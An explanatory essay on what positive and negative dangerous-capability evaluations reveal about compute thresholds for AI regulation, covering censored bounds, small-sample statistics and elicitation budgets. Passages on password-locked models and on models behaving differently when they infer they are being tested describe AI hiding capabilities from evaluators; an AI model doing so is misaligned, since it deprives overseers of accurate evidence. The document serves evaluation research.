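# What negative and positive dangerous-capability evaluations reveal about training-compute thresholds

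## Evaluations, training compute and censored results

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or producing a virus. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these evaluations on new models. Evaluators take a *positive result*, or rule-in, to show that a model has the capability, and a *negative result*, or rule-out, to show that the model lacks it. Most evaluations inform decisions about whether to release a single model, and with what safeguards. Some people hope to use the accumulated results to work out how much computation it takes to train a model with a given dangerous capability, so that governments could cap training below that amount.

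### What an evaluation tests

Evaluators cannot stage a real catastrophe, so they test models on proxy tasks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these tasks as chosen to give strong evidence about whether a model is near or past the level of skill that makes severe harm possible. Choosing them is hard because an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. By that standard, a model that explains uranium enrichment well changes little for someone who has no centrifuges.

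The tests vary a good deal in cost and realism. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the large developers, lists three common types. The cheapest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment checks for one skill that experts believe an attacker must have to succeed. A threat simulation runs a substantial part of the attack from start to finish.

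AISI's cyber ranges are of the last kind. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test because it wanted to know what the models could do, rather than what the public versions would refuse to do.

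Biology evaluations more often test whether a model helps a person, which a randomised trial measures most directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

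That result is negative but imprecise. Because so few participants finished, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled a novice's chances. There were also hints of a partial benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and people with AI tended to get further through the procedures.

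### What elicitation adds

When a model fails a test, either it lacks the ability or the test did not draw it out. *Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) and computing budget. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance an evaluation drew out and what stronger elicitation could draw out, and it can be large.

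The wet-lab trial shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with molecular cloning, where the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent bad advice from the mid-2025 models. They found that newer models gave more accurate advice, which suggests that the 2025 models lacked the ability to help. But Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities. On biology problems that people solve at a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, yet the models working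 alone often beat the novices who were using them.

A negative result from an uplift trial applies to a model used by particular people. Untrained participants are a fair sample if the threat is an untrained attacker, but not if it is a well-funded group with its own engineers. In that case, evaluators have to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the group could.

### Training compute and the case for capping it

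*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. It measures a total, not a speed: Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take roughly a thousand such chips a year. (Real runs never reach the rated speed.)

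Governments can limit training compute before anyone knows what a model will be able to do, although banning dangerous capabilities directly seems better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting progress towards superintelligence, has drafted an international treaty that would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. Its drafters, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer a limit based on what the trained system can do, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the same point about national regulation: developers often discover a capability only after training or even after release, when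 someone may already have misused the model or stolen it.

A developer can estimate compute earlier, before training starts, because a large run has to be planned in detail. The estimate depends on the model's design and the amount of training data. By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to measure, that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model, and that a developer cannot easily cut it without making the model worse.

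Compute thresholds rely on an indirect link between compute and danger. More compute lowers a model's prediction error fairly regularly, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler regard every step as imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that regulators should examine more closely. A treaty that prohibits training above a threshold relies much more heavily on compute. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they choose a low limit for that reason. The strict limits in four published proposals, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

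### Threshold compute

All these proposals are guesses at *threshold compute*, written T, which is the least training compute at which a given recipe yields a model with a given capability. A *recipe* is the set of algorithms, data and post-training methods that a developer uses to make a model with a given amount of compute. A model has a capability, as the term is used here, if good elicitation could draw it out, whether or not anyone has yet done so.

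T is specific to a training recipe because the same amount of compute can produce models with very different capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o by training it further to reason at length. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer on each question, but the additional training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original training compute, and Epoch AI judges that spending the same compute on more of the original kind of training would have achieved almost nothing. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A regulator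 who applied a threshold for recipes without distillation to recipes with it would be badly misled.

DistilBERT also raises the question of which compute to count, since the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The EU's AI Act leans towards including later stages and the generation of synthetic data. The definition of T works under either rule, but estimates of T are comparable only if they use the same one.

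The definition of elicitation includes fine-tuning, and a recipe includes post-training, so the two can overlap. A natural way to separate them is to count the training a developer does to produce the model as part of the recipe, and whatever evaluators do afterwards to find out what the finished model can do as elicitation. This distinction works as long as the evaluators' fine-tuning is small compared with the original training run.

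T also falls over time. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and every source here that discusses compute limits treats this as a problem for such limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that dangerous training runs will become possible with less and less compute. A cap would not necessarily stop the decline. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that even a limit as low as the compute used for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations in its catalogue. Scher and colleagues accept this point, and their treaty would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. An estimate of T based on one year's training recipes is therefore likely to be too high for the next year's.

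### Two meanings of "bound"

Nobody observes the threshold T directly. Evaluators test a finished model, made with some compute C, and learn at most whether T is above or below C. Statisticians call an observation *censored* when it places a quantity above a value, below a value or between two values without giving the quantity itself. In the wet-lab trial, for example, a participant who had not finished a task when the study ended would have needed some longer, unknown time. Hong and colleagues plotted completion times with Kaplan–Meier curves, a standard method for such data. They knew exactly when the successful participants finished, whereas someone who tests a single model and sees it succeed at C still doesn't know how much less compute would have been enough.

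The word "bound" causes confusion here because each result bounds the model's ability and the threshold T in opposite directions. A negative result puts an upper bound on the model's ability and a lower bound on T, because if the model is too weak at compute C, the recipe needs more than C. A positive result puts a lower bound on the model's ability and an upper bound on T.

| Result | Bound on the model's capability | Bound on T | Name of the observation |
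|---|---|---|---|
| Negative at compute C | Upper | Lower: T > C | Right-censored |
| Positive at compute C | Lower | Upper: T ≤ C | Left-censored |
| Negative at C₁ and positive at a larger C₂, same recipe | – | Both: C₁ < T ≤ C₂ | Interval-censored |

"Right" and "left" refer to where T lies on a line of increasing compute, seen from C.

Even with perfect tests, a negative result bounds T only under an assumption that a positive result doesn't need. If the model at C has the capability, T ≤ C follows from the definition, since T is the *least* compute that suffices. If the model at C lacks it, T > C follows only if a recipe never loses the capability as compute grows. Otherwise some smaller model might have had it. This assumption has exceptions. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse, although on some of them still larger models did better again. The assumption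 still seems reasonable for broad skills like hacking.

Take an invented recipe at two sizes. A developer trains a small model with 10²⁴ FLOP and a large one with 10²⁵, changing nothing else. Evaluators give each model 20 attempts at breaking into a simulated network. The small model fails every time. The large one gets in nine times, and a second team reproduces the success. Taken at face value, the results put T above 10²⁴ and at or below 10²⁵. That is a factor of ten, and nothing in the two results favours one part of the interval over another. (The real results on Zero Energy look like a pair of this kind, but GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models would bracket a threshold only if they shared a recipe, and models from successive generations seldom do.)

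Suppose that six months later another team gives the small model better tools and more time, and it also breaks in repeatedly. It hasn't been retrained, so its training compute is still 10²⁴. T must therefore be at or below 10²⁴, which is outside the old interval. The large model's result can't be reversed in this way, because more effort might have raised its nine successes to 20 but could not have turned them into failures.

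In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success establishes conclusively that a model can do at least what was tested, whereas a failure establishes no upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best a model can do. This asymmetry is central to their case against relying on evaluations for safety. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi make a related statistical criticism in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, arguing that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

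Applied to training compute, the thesis is that the bound T > C from a negative result is only as reliable as the evaluators' best attempt at elicitation, while the bound T ≤ C from a positive result would survive better elicitation. "Conclusively" is probably too strong a word for positive results, though, because the model may have seen the answers in training or a human helper may have done the difficult part. These errors can make T ≤ C wrong even when elicitation is strong. How asymmetric the evidence is depends on how often they happen compared with missed capabilities.

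## What a failed test shows about a model

A model can fail a test through bad luck. The small model in the invented example failed all 20 of its attempts to break into a simulated network, but a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would also fail all 20 about 12% of the time. More attempts make this kind of error less likely.

### Zero successes in n attempts

Let p be the chance that a model succeeds on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper 95% confidence limit on p is the value at which n straight failures would still happen 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives

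p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the *rule of three* and use it when n is above about 30. For the 20 failed break-ins, the exact formula is better and gives a limit of 13.9%.

Doctors use the same formula for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) used the exact version to plan small trials. Up to 31% of patients on the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the trial shows with 90% confidence that the rate with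 the treatment is below 31%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the formula to benchmarks that test whether a model produces harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 adversarial prompts. If none of them produces harmful output, the upper limit on the rate of harmful output is 0.57%. For the largest benchmark in Kaur's review, which has 2,100 prompts, the limit is 0.14%.

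A model within those limits could still do a lot of harm. At the 0.14% limit, it would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. That is dangerous if the attacker can retry easily and recognise a success, as a hacker often can, but it matters less if every attempt takes weeks in a laboratory. So a claim that a model has a capability needs to include a success rate, and so does any estimate of T.

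The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that adopting upper 95% limits out of caution may backfire when analysts use the limits in later calculations. After no successes in 520 trials, someone who began by treating every rate as equally likely should expect a rate of about 0.19%, a third of the limit. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, gives 0.10%. Winkler and colleagues would rather have analysts state what they already know and use the whole distribution of possible rates in later calculations.

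### Repeated and related trials

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, and most test sets contain fewer of them than they seem to. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and evaluators often run each task several times. A model that fails one version of a question will probably fail the others, so the later failures add little evidence that it lacks the capability.

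Survey statisticians measure this overlap with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups of trials. With m trials in each group, the variance of the average result grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the *design effect*. The *effective sample size* is n divided by the design effect. In one of Kaur's examples, each template yields 25 prompts and ρ is only 0.1, but the design effect is still 3.4. A set of 520 such prompts would be worth about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three would then give a limit of about 2%.

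Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into such a formula is only a shortcut, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from group to group. In this example, that model gives a limit of about 1.2%, which is lower than the shortcut's limit but still twice the limit calculated from the raw count of prompts.

The correlation (ρ) varies widely between tests. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a ρ of about 0.74 among variants of the same school mathematics problem, but only about 0.04 among coding tasks from the same software repository. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ near 0.9, so its design effect is about 40 and its effective sample is roughly 130 questions.

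Running the same task again helps least. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem (ρ) was 0.744, so five runs carried about as much information as 1.3 separate problems. More runs would hardly have raised that figure, because the effective number of trials from one problem can't exceed 1/ρ. The same limit applies when models act as graders. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one answer by one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

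How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 20 failed break-ins support an upper limit of 13.9% on the model's success rate against that one network. For networks in general, if break-ins were as strongly correlated as Zhou and colleagues' programming runs, the 20 attempts would provide about as much evidence as one attempt on each of 1.3 networks. Break-ins may be less correlated, because Zhou and colleagues used a sampling setting that makes a model's answers fairly consistent. The evaluator can't measure the correlation by testing one network, because that gives no information about how much networks differ.

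Sloppy reporting can hide the unit of analysis. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produced harmful answers (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate a user would encounter.

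### How far a negative result should shift the odds

A regulator cannot tell from a confidence limit how much to change their mind, so Kaur uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. After a test, the odds that a model has some property equal the earlier odds multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of the test result if the model has the property, divided by its probability if the model lacks it.

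Let q₁ be the rate at which a testing procedure succeeds on models with the property, and q₀ the rate at which it succeeds on models without it. The procedure fails n independent times with probability (1 − q₁)ⁿ in one case and (1 − q₀)ⁿ in the other, so n negative results multiply the odds by

[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur expresses the strength of the evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds.

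Suppose that, on the 520-prompt benchmark, an unacceptably risky model gives harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 (q₁ = 0.001) and an acceptable one on one in 2,000 (q₀ = 0.0005). No harmful output on any of the 520 prompts would multiply the odds that the model is unacceptably risky by (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77. This is very little evidence (0.38 bits). Someone who thought the model was 50% likely to be unacceptably risky would lower that to about 44%.

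Suppose a skilled team runs one campaign against a model, and such campaigns succeed against 90% of models with the property and 10% of models without it. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model has the property are multiplied by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, enough to lower a 50% probability to 10%. The benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

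These rates are illustrative, but they show why a high success rate alone doesn't make a procedure informative. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of models with the property and 85% of those without it, five failed campaigns would provide 2.92 bits of evidence against the property, less than a single failure of the more discriminating procedure. If the two rates were equal, the failures would provide no evidence.

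The number of bits of evidence needed depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds that a model is unsafe and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Before release, a test that finds no harmful responses must cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model's harm rate is 1% and a safe model's is half that, 915 prompts are enough. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.1%, the test needs 9,204 prompts, and at 0.01% it needs 92,097.

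### When a clean sheet is the stronger evidence

In part, Kaur's paper defends benchmarks against critics who think them close to worthless. Its most surprising result is that finding no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence than finding one. Finding none is more informative when a risky model would be expected to produce more of them. If such a model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, it would be unlikely to produce none.

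Kaur compares a clean sheet with a single harmful output by testing both against the same two hypotheses, a risky model with harm rate p and an acceptable one with harm rate rp, where r is less than 1. For a benchmark of n prompts, the two results carry equal weight when p is about ln(1/r)/[2n(1 − r)]. With r = 0.5 this is roughly 0.69/n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. The clean sheet carries more weight above that rate, and the single harmful output carries more below it. Because this rate falls as n grows, a clean sheet on a larger benchmark is worth citing for rarer harms.

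| Risky model's harm rate | No harmful output in 520 prompts | Exactly one harmful output in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.78 bits towards safety | 2.77 bits towards safety |
| 0.5% | 1.88 bits towards safety | 0.88 bits towards safety |
| 0.2% | 0.75 bits towards safety | 0.25 bits towards danger |
| 0.1% | 0.38 bits towards safety | 0.63 bits towards danger |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits towards safety | 0.96 bits towards danger |

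The row for 0.2%, which applies Kaur's formulas to a rate between the published ones, is the only row where the two results point in opposite directions and the clean sheet is the stronger evidence. At 1%, the risky model should produce about 5.2 harmful outputs and the acceptable model about 2.6, so seeing just one is evidence for the acceptable model. Kaur notes that a single harmful output starts to favour the acceptable model at twice the crossing rate, about 0.27% here. The paper's headline comparison, in which a clean sheet at a 1% harm rate carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful output, is calculated correctly, but both results favour the acceptable model. A clean sheet outweighs an actual warning only between the crossing rate and twice that rate.

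Benchmarks stop helping when harms are very rare. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response cannot halve the odds that a model is risky if the risky model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence.

### Harm rates and capabilities

All the figures in the table measure how often a model produces harmful output. Both hypotheses describe models that sometimes produce it, and red-team prompts largely test whether a model refuses. A model that refuses every time may still be fully capable, which is why AISI switches safeguards off for its cyber tests. The rule of three can bound a success rate on any task, but Kaur's 0.38 bits and the crossing rate have almost no bearing on T.

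Kaur treats capability as the separate question of whether a model could produce the output under *any* elicitation procedure. One reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that it could, as long as false positives are rare. Kaur argues that a negative result has a likelihood ratio near 1, however many prompts the benchmark contains. Kaur considers it invalid to compare a negative result's evidence about rates with a harmful output's evidence about capability.

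Negative results can be good evidence that a model lacks a capability. If every capable model gave the output on at least one prompt in 1,000, a capable model would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 prompts without giving it. Negative results provide almost no evidence only if the test would almost never draw out the capability from a model that has it. A test's own negative results cannot show whether it is that weak.

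### Positive controls

When the property is a capability, q₁ is the test's *sensitivity*, the probability that a model with the capability tests positive. The test's *specificity*, the probability that a model without the capability tests negative, is 1 − q₀. An incapable model will seldom complete a demanding task, so q₀ is often near zero and the likelihood ratio of a negative result is close to 1 − q₁. A negative result then provides one bit of evidence against the capability if the test's sensitivity is 50%, 3.3 bits if it is 90%, and almost none if it is 5%.

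Evaluators can only measure a test's sensitivity on a *positive control*, a model that they already know has the capability. A failure on a new model is evidence that it lacks the capability if the procedure succeeds on the control nine times in ten, but is uninformative if the procedure usually fails on the control too. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but hardly ever report how often their procedures succeed on them, and that nobody can weigh a negative result without this rate.

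One way to make a positive control is to hide a capability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. An evaluator can then try to recover the skills without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover them fully. Fine-tuning may be less reliable where good demonstrations don't exist, for instance where the model is better at the task than any human demonstrator.

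That exception covers some of the capabilities that worry people most. Password locks may also be unusually easy to undo, since fine-tuning on one locked skill sometimes unlocked others with different passwords. A test could therefore uncover the locked skills in such controls and still miss a skill that a model has never clearly displayed. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. If only the new model does this, the control makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

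The control also needs enough trials. Nine successes in ten campaigns give a 95% interval for q₁ of about 56% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is 56% and q₀ is still 0.1, a failed campaign against a new model provides about one bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

Trials are easy to miscount. In an adaptive campaign, an expert might send a hundred prompts, choosing each one after reading the reply to the last. Because those prompts depend on one another, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. A hundred independent failures would put an upper limit of about 3% on the success rate, but the exact formula with n = 1 gives a limit of 95%. A single failed campaign therefore provides almost no evidence on its own about how often such campaigns would succeed. It is informative only in combination with what the positive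 control has already shown about the procedure.

### Elicitation that nobody tried

Every number so far describes a particular procedure. Let q(e) be the rate at which a model succeeds under elicitation method e. Zero successes in n trials with e put an upper limit on q(e), and a larger n lowers that limit. But whether n is 520 or five million, these trials put no limit on q(e′) for a different method e′, so q(e′) could be anything from 0 to 1. Kaur makes the same argument about prompts: finding no harm on one set places no limit on the harm rate on a different set, unless a further assumption links the two.

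According to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about a model that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. An evaluator who infers T > C from a failed test has to assume that no better elicitation method would have succeeded. That assumption is hard to accept because, according to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

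Repeating a whole campaign can't rule out a capability that only shows up with a technique neither team knows. Suppose that a procedure never succeeds on incapable models and succeeds in 90% of campaigns on 95% of capable models, but that the other 5% need a technique the field hasn't discovered. Five failed campaigns would then cut the odds of capability by a factor of about 20, not the 100,000 that an evaluator would calculate by ignoring that 5%. A thousand more failures would leave the factor at about 20, and only new methods could raise it.

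*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should have to state and defend certain assumptions before they cite a negative result as evidence of safety. One is that elicitation was adequate. Another is that the proxy task is necessary for the real harm. If an attacker could skip the step that the model failed, the failure doesn't rule out the harm. Developers must also have considered every relevant route to harm.

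Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators may be able to defend a claim of adequate elicitation when the worry is human misuse. Evaluators can fine-tune the model and work with versions that have had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. They then have to elicit more from the model than particular attackers could, rather than find its absolute limit. This advantage disappears if someone steals the model or its developer publishes the weights. It also doesn't help with a model that might cause harm on its own initiative. Evaluators would then have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim that they have. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

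## How stronger elicitation turns failures into successes

Evaluators can measure how much a negative result depends on their own effort by retesting the same model and trying harder. The easiest thing to increase is *inference compute*, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. Evaluators usually count it in tokens and stop an attempt at a set limit. A model that fails with a limit of one million tokens may lack the ability, or it may be able to succeed with a limit of two million.

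### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at AISI with up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and reused AISI's earlier results for two cybersecurity benchmarks. Each model made five attempts at each task, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt.

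The methods were deliberately simple. Besides raising the limit, the researchers had each model summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up and then continue. On the five main benchmarks, they also let it submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other they only acknowledged receiving it. Each attempt received the score of its best answer.

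The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that have the same total budget. The gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Gain from raising the limit | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
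| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Higher token limits helped most on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models fix real software, nearly doubling the limit added almost nothing to the score, partly because evaluators already allow many tokens for software tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article on the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

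Resubmitting helped on every benchmark. An evaluator who accepted only the first answer on SWE-Bench Pro would report a score about 14 points too low, even with a generous token limit. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. Whether the points gained from feedback should count depends on the threat. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic when something outside the model can check the answer. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone who wants expert advice may be unable to check it.

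Models solve more hacking tasks when they are allowed longer attempts. In AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, a model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw in a computer system. All ten models tested on it were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. For about 8% of its cyber tasks, AISI found that models succeeded only with 10 million tokens or more. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

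Attackers could easily afford attempts of this length. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers earlier work with the security company Irregular, reports that attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

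Modest token limits used to be more defensible because many older models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra tokens rarely changed the result. In the work with Irregular, recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. A limit that was adequate for one generation can therefore understate what the next can do. Newer models also gain less from splitting the budget across several attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Evaluators therefore can't rely on the elicitation that worked best on last year's models.

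### Checking for a plateau

An evaluator can check whether more tokens would have helped by looking at how fast the score was still rising at the limit. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from one doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301) gives g, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model solves 40% of tasks within 25 million tokens and 43% within 50 million, g is about 10 percentage points, and the 43% is only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as having levelled off when g is below one percentage point.

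This standard is strict on a large benchmark. A model that tries each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times makes 355 attempts, and it can count as having levelled off only if at most one of them succeeds in the second half of the token budget. One such success gives a g of 0.94, and two give 1.9.

A plateau is much weaker evidence on a small benchmark. Each model made 60 attempts at the FrontierMath problems in each version of the test. A single late success would put g at 5.5 points, so the curve counts as level only if there are none. But even with zero late successes in 60 attempts, the true rate could still be about 5% by the rule of three, which corresponds to a g of about 17 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the 60 attempts are repeated tries at only 12 problems.

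HealthBench has the clearest plateau. It grades replies to medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Raising the limit more than 600-fold added 0.3 points. So some negative results hold up when evaluators allow more tokens, but they may not hold up under other kinds of elicitation. When the researchers converted HealthBench scores to pass or fail, resubmitting raised the pass rate by 14 points and ten parallel attempts raised it by 28. To get these gains in practice, someone would have to recognise the best answer without the grading criteria, and the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

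The plateau test can badly mislead when a model has no successes. A pass-or-fail score on The Last Ones would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million would have calculated g = 0 and wrongly concluded that more tokens wouldn't help. AISI avoids this by giving credit for each of the range's 32 steps. On that measure, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, and Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one.

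Task length gives another check on whether a token limit was high enough. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens rose roughly as the time to the power of 0.7 to 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The trend is loose, but it can show that a limit was far too low for a task. It also helps explain why estimates of the longest task a model can complete depend on the budget. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that a further increase would not bring harder tasks within a model's reach.

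### Tools and fine-tuning

Extra tokens help little if the model has no good way to use them. The AI Security Institute's elicitation techniques include having several copies of a model criticise each other's work. McFadyen and colleagues used one general-purpose *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and describe their gains as a conservative lower bound. A curve that is flat with their scaffold might rise with a better one.

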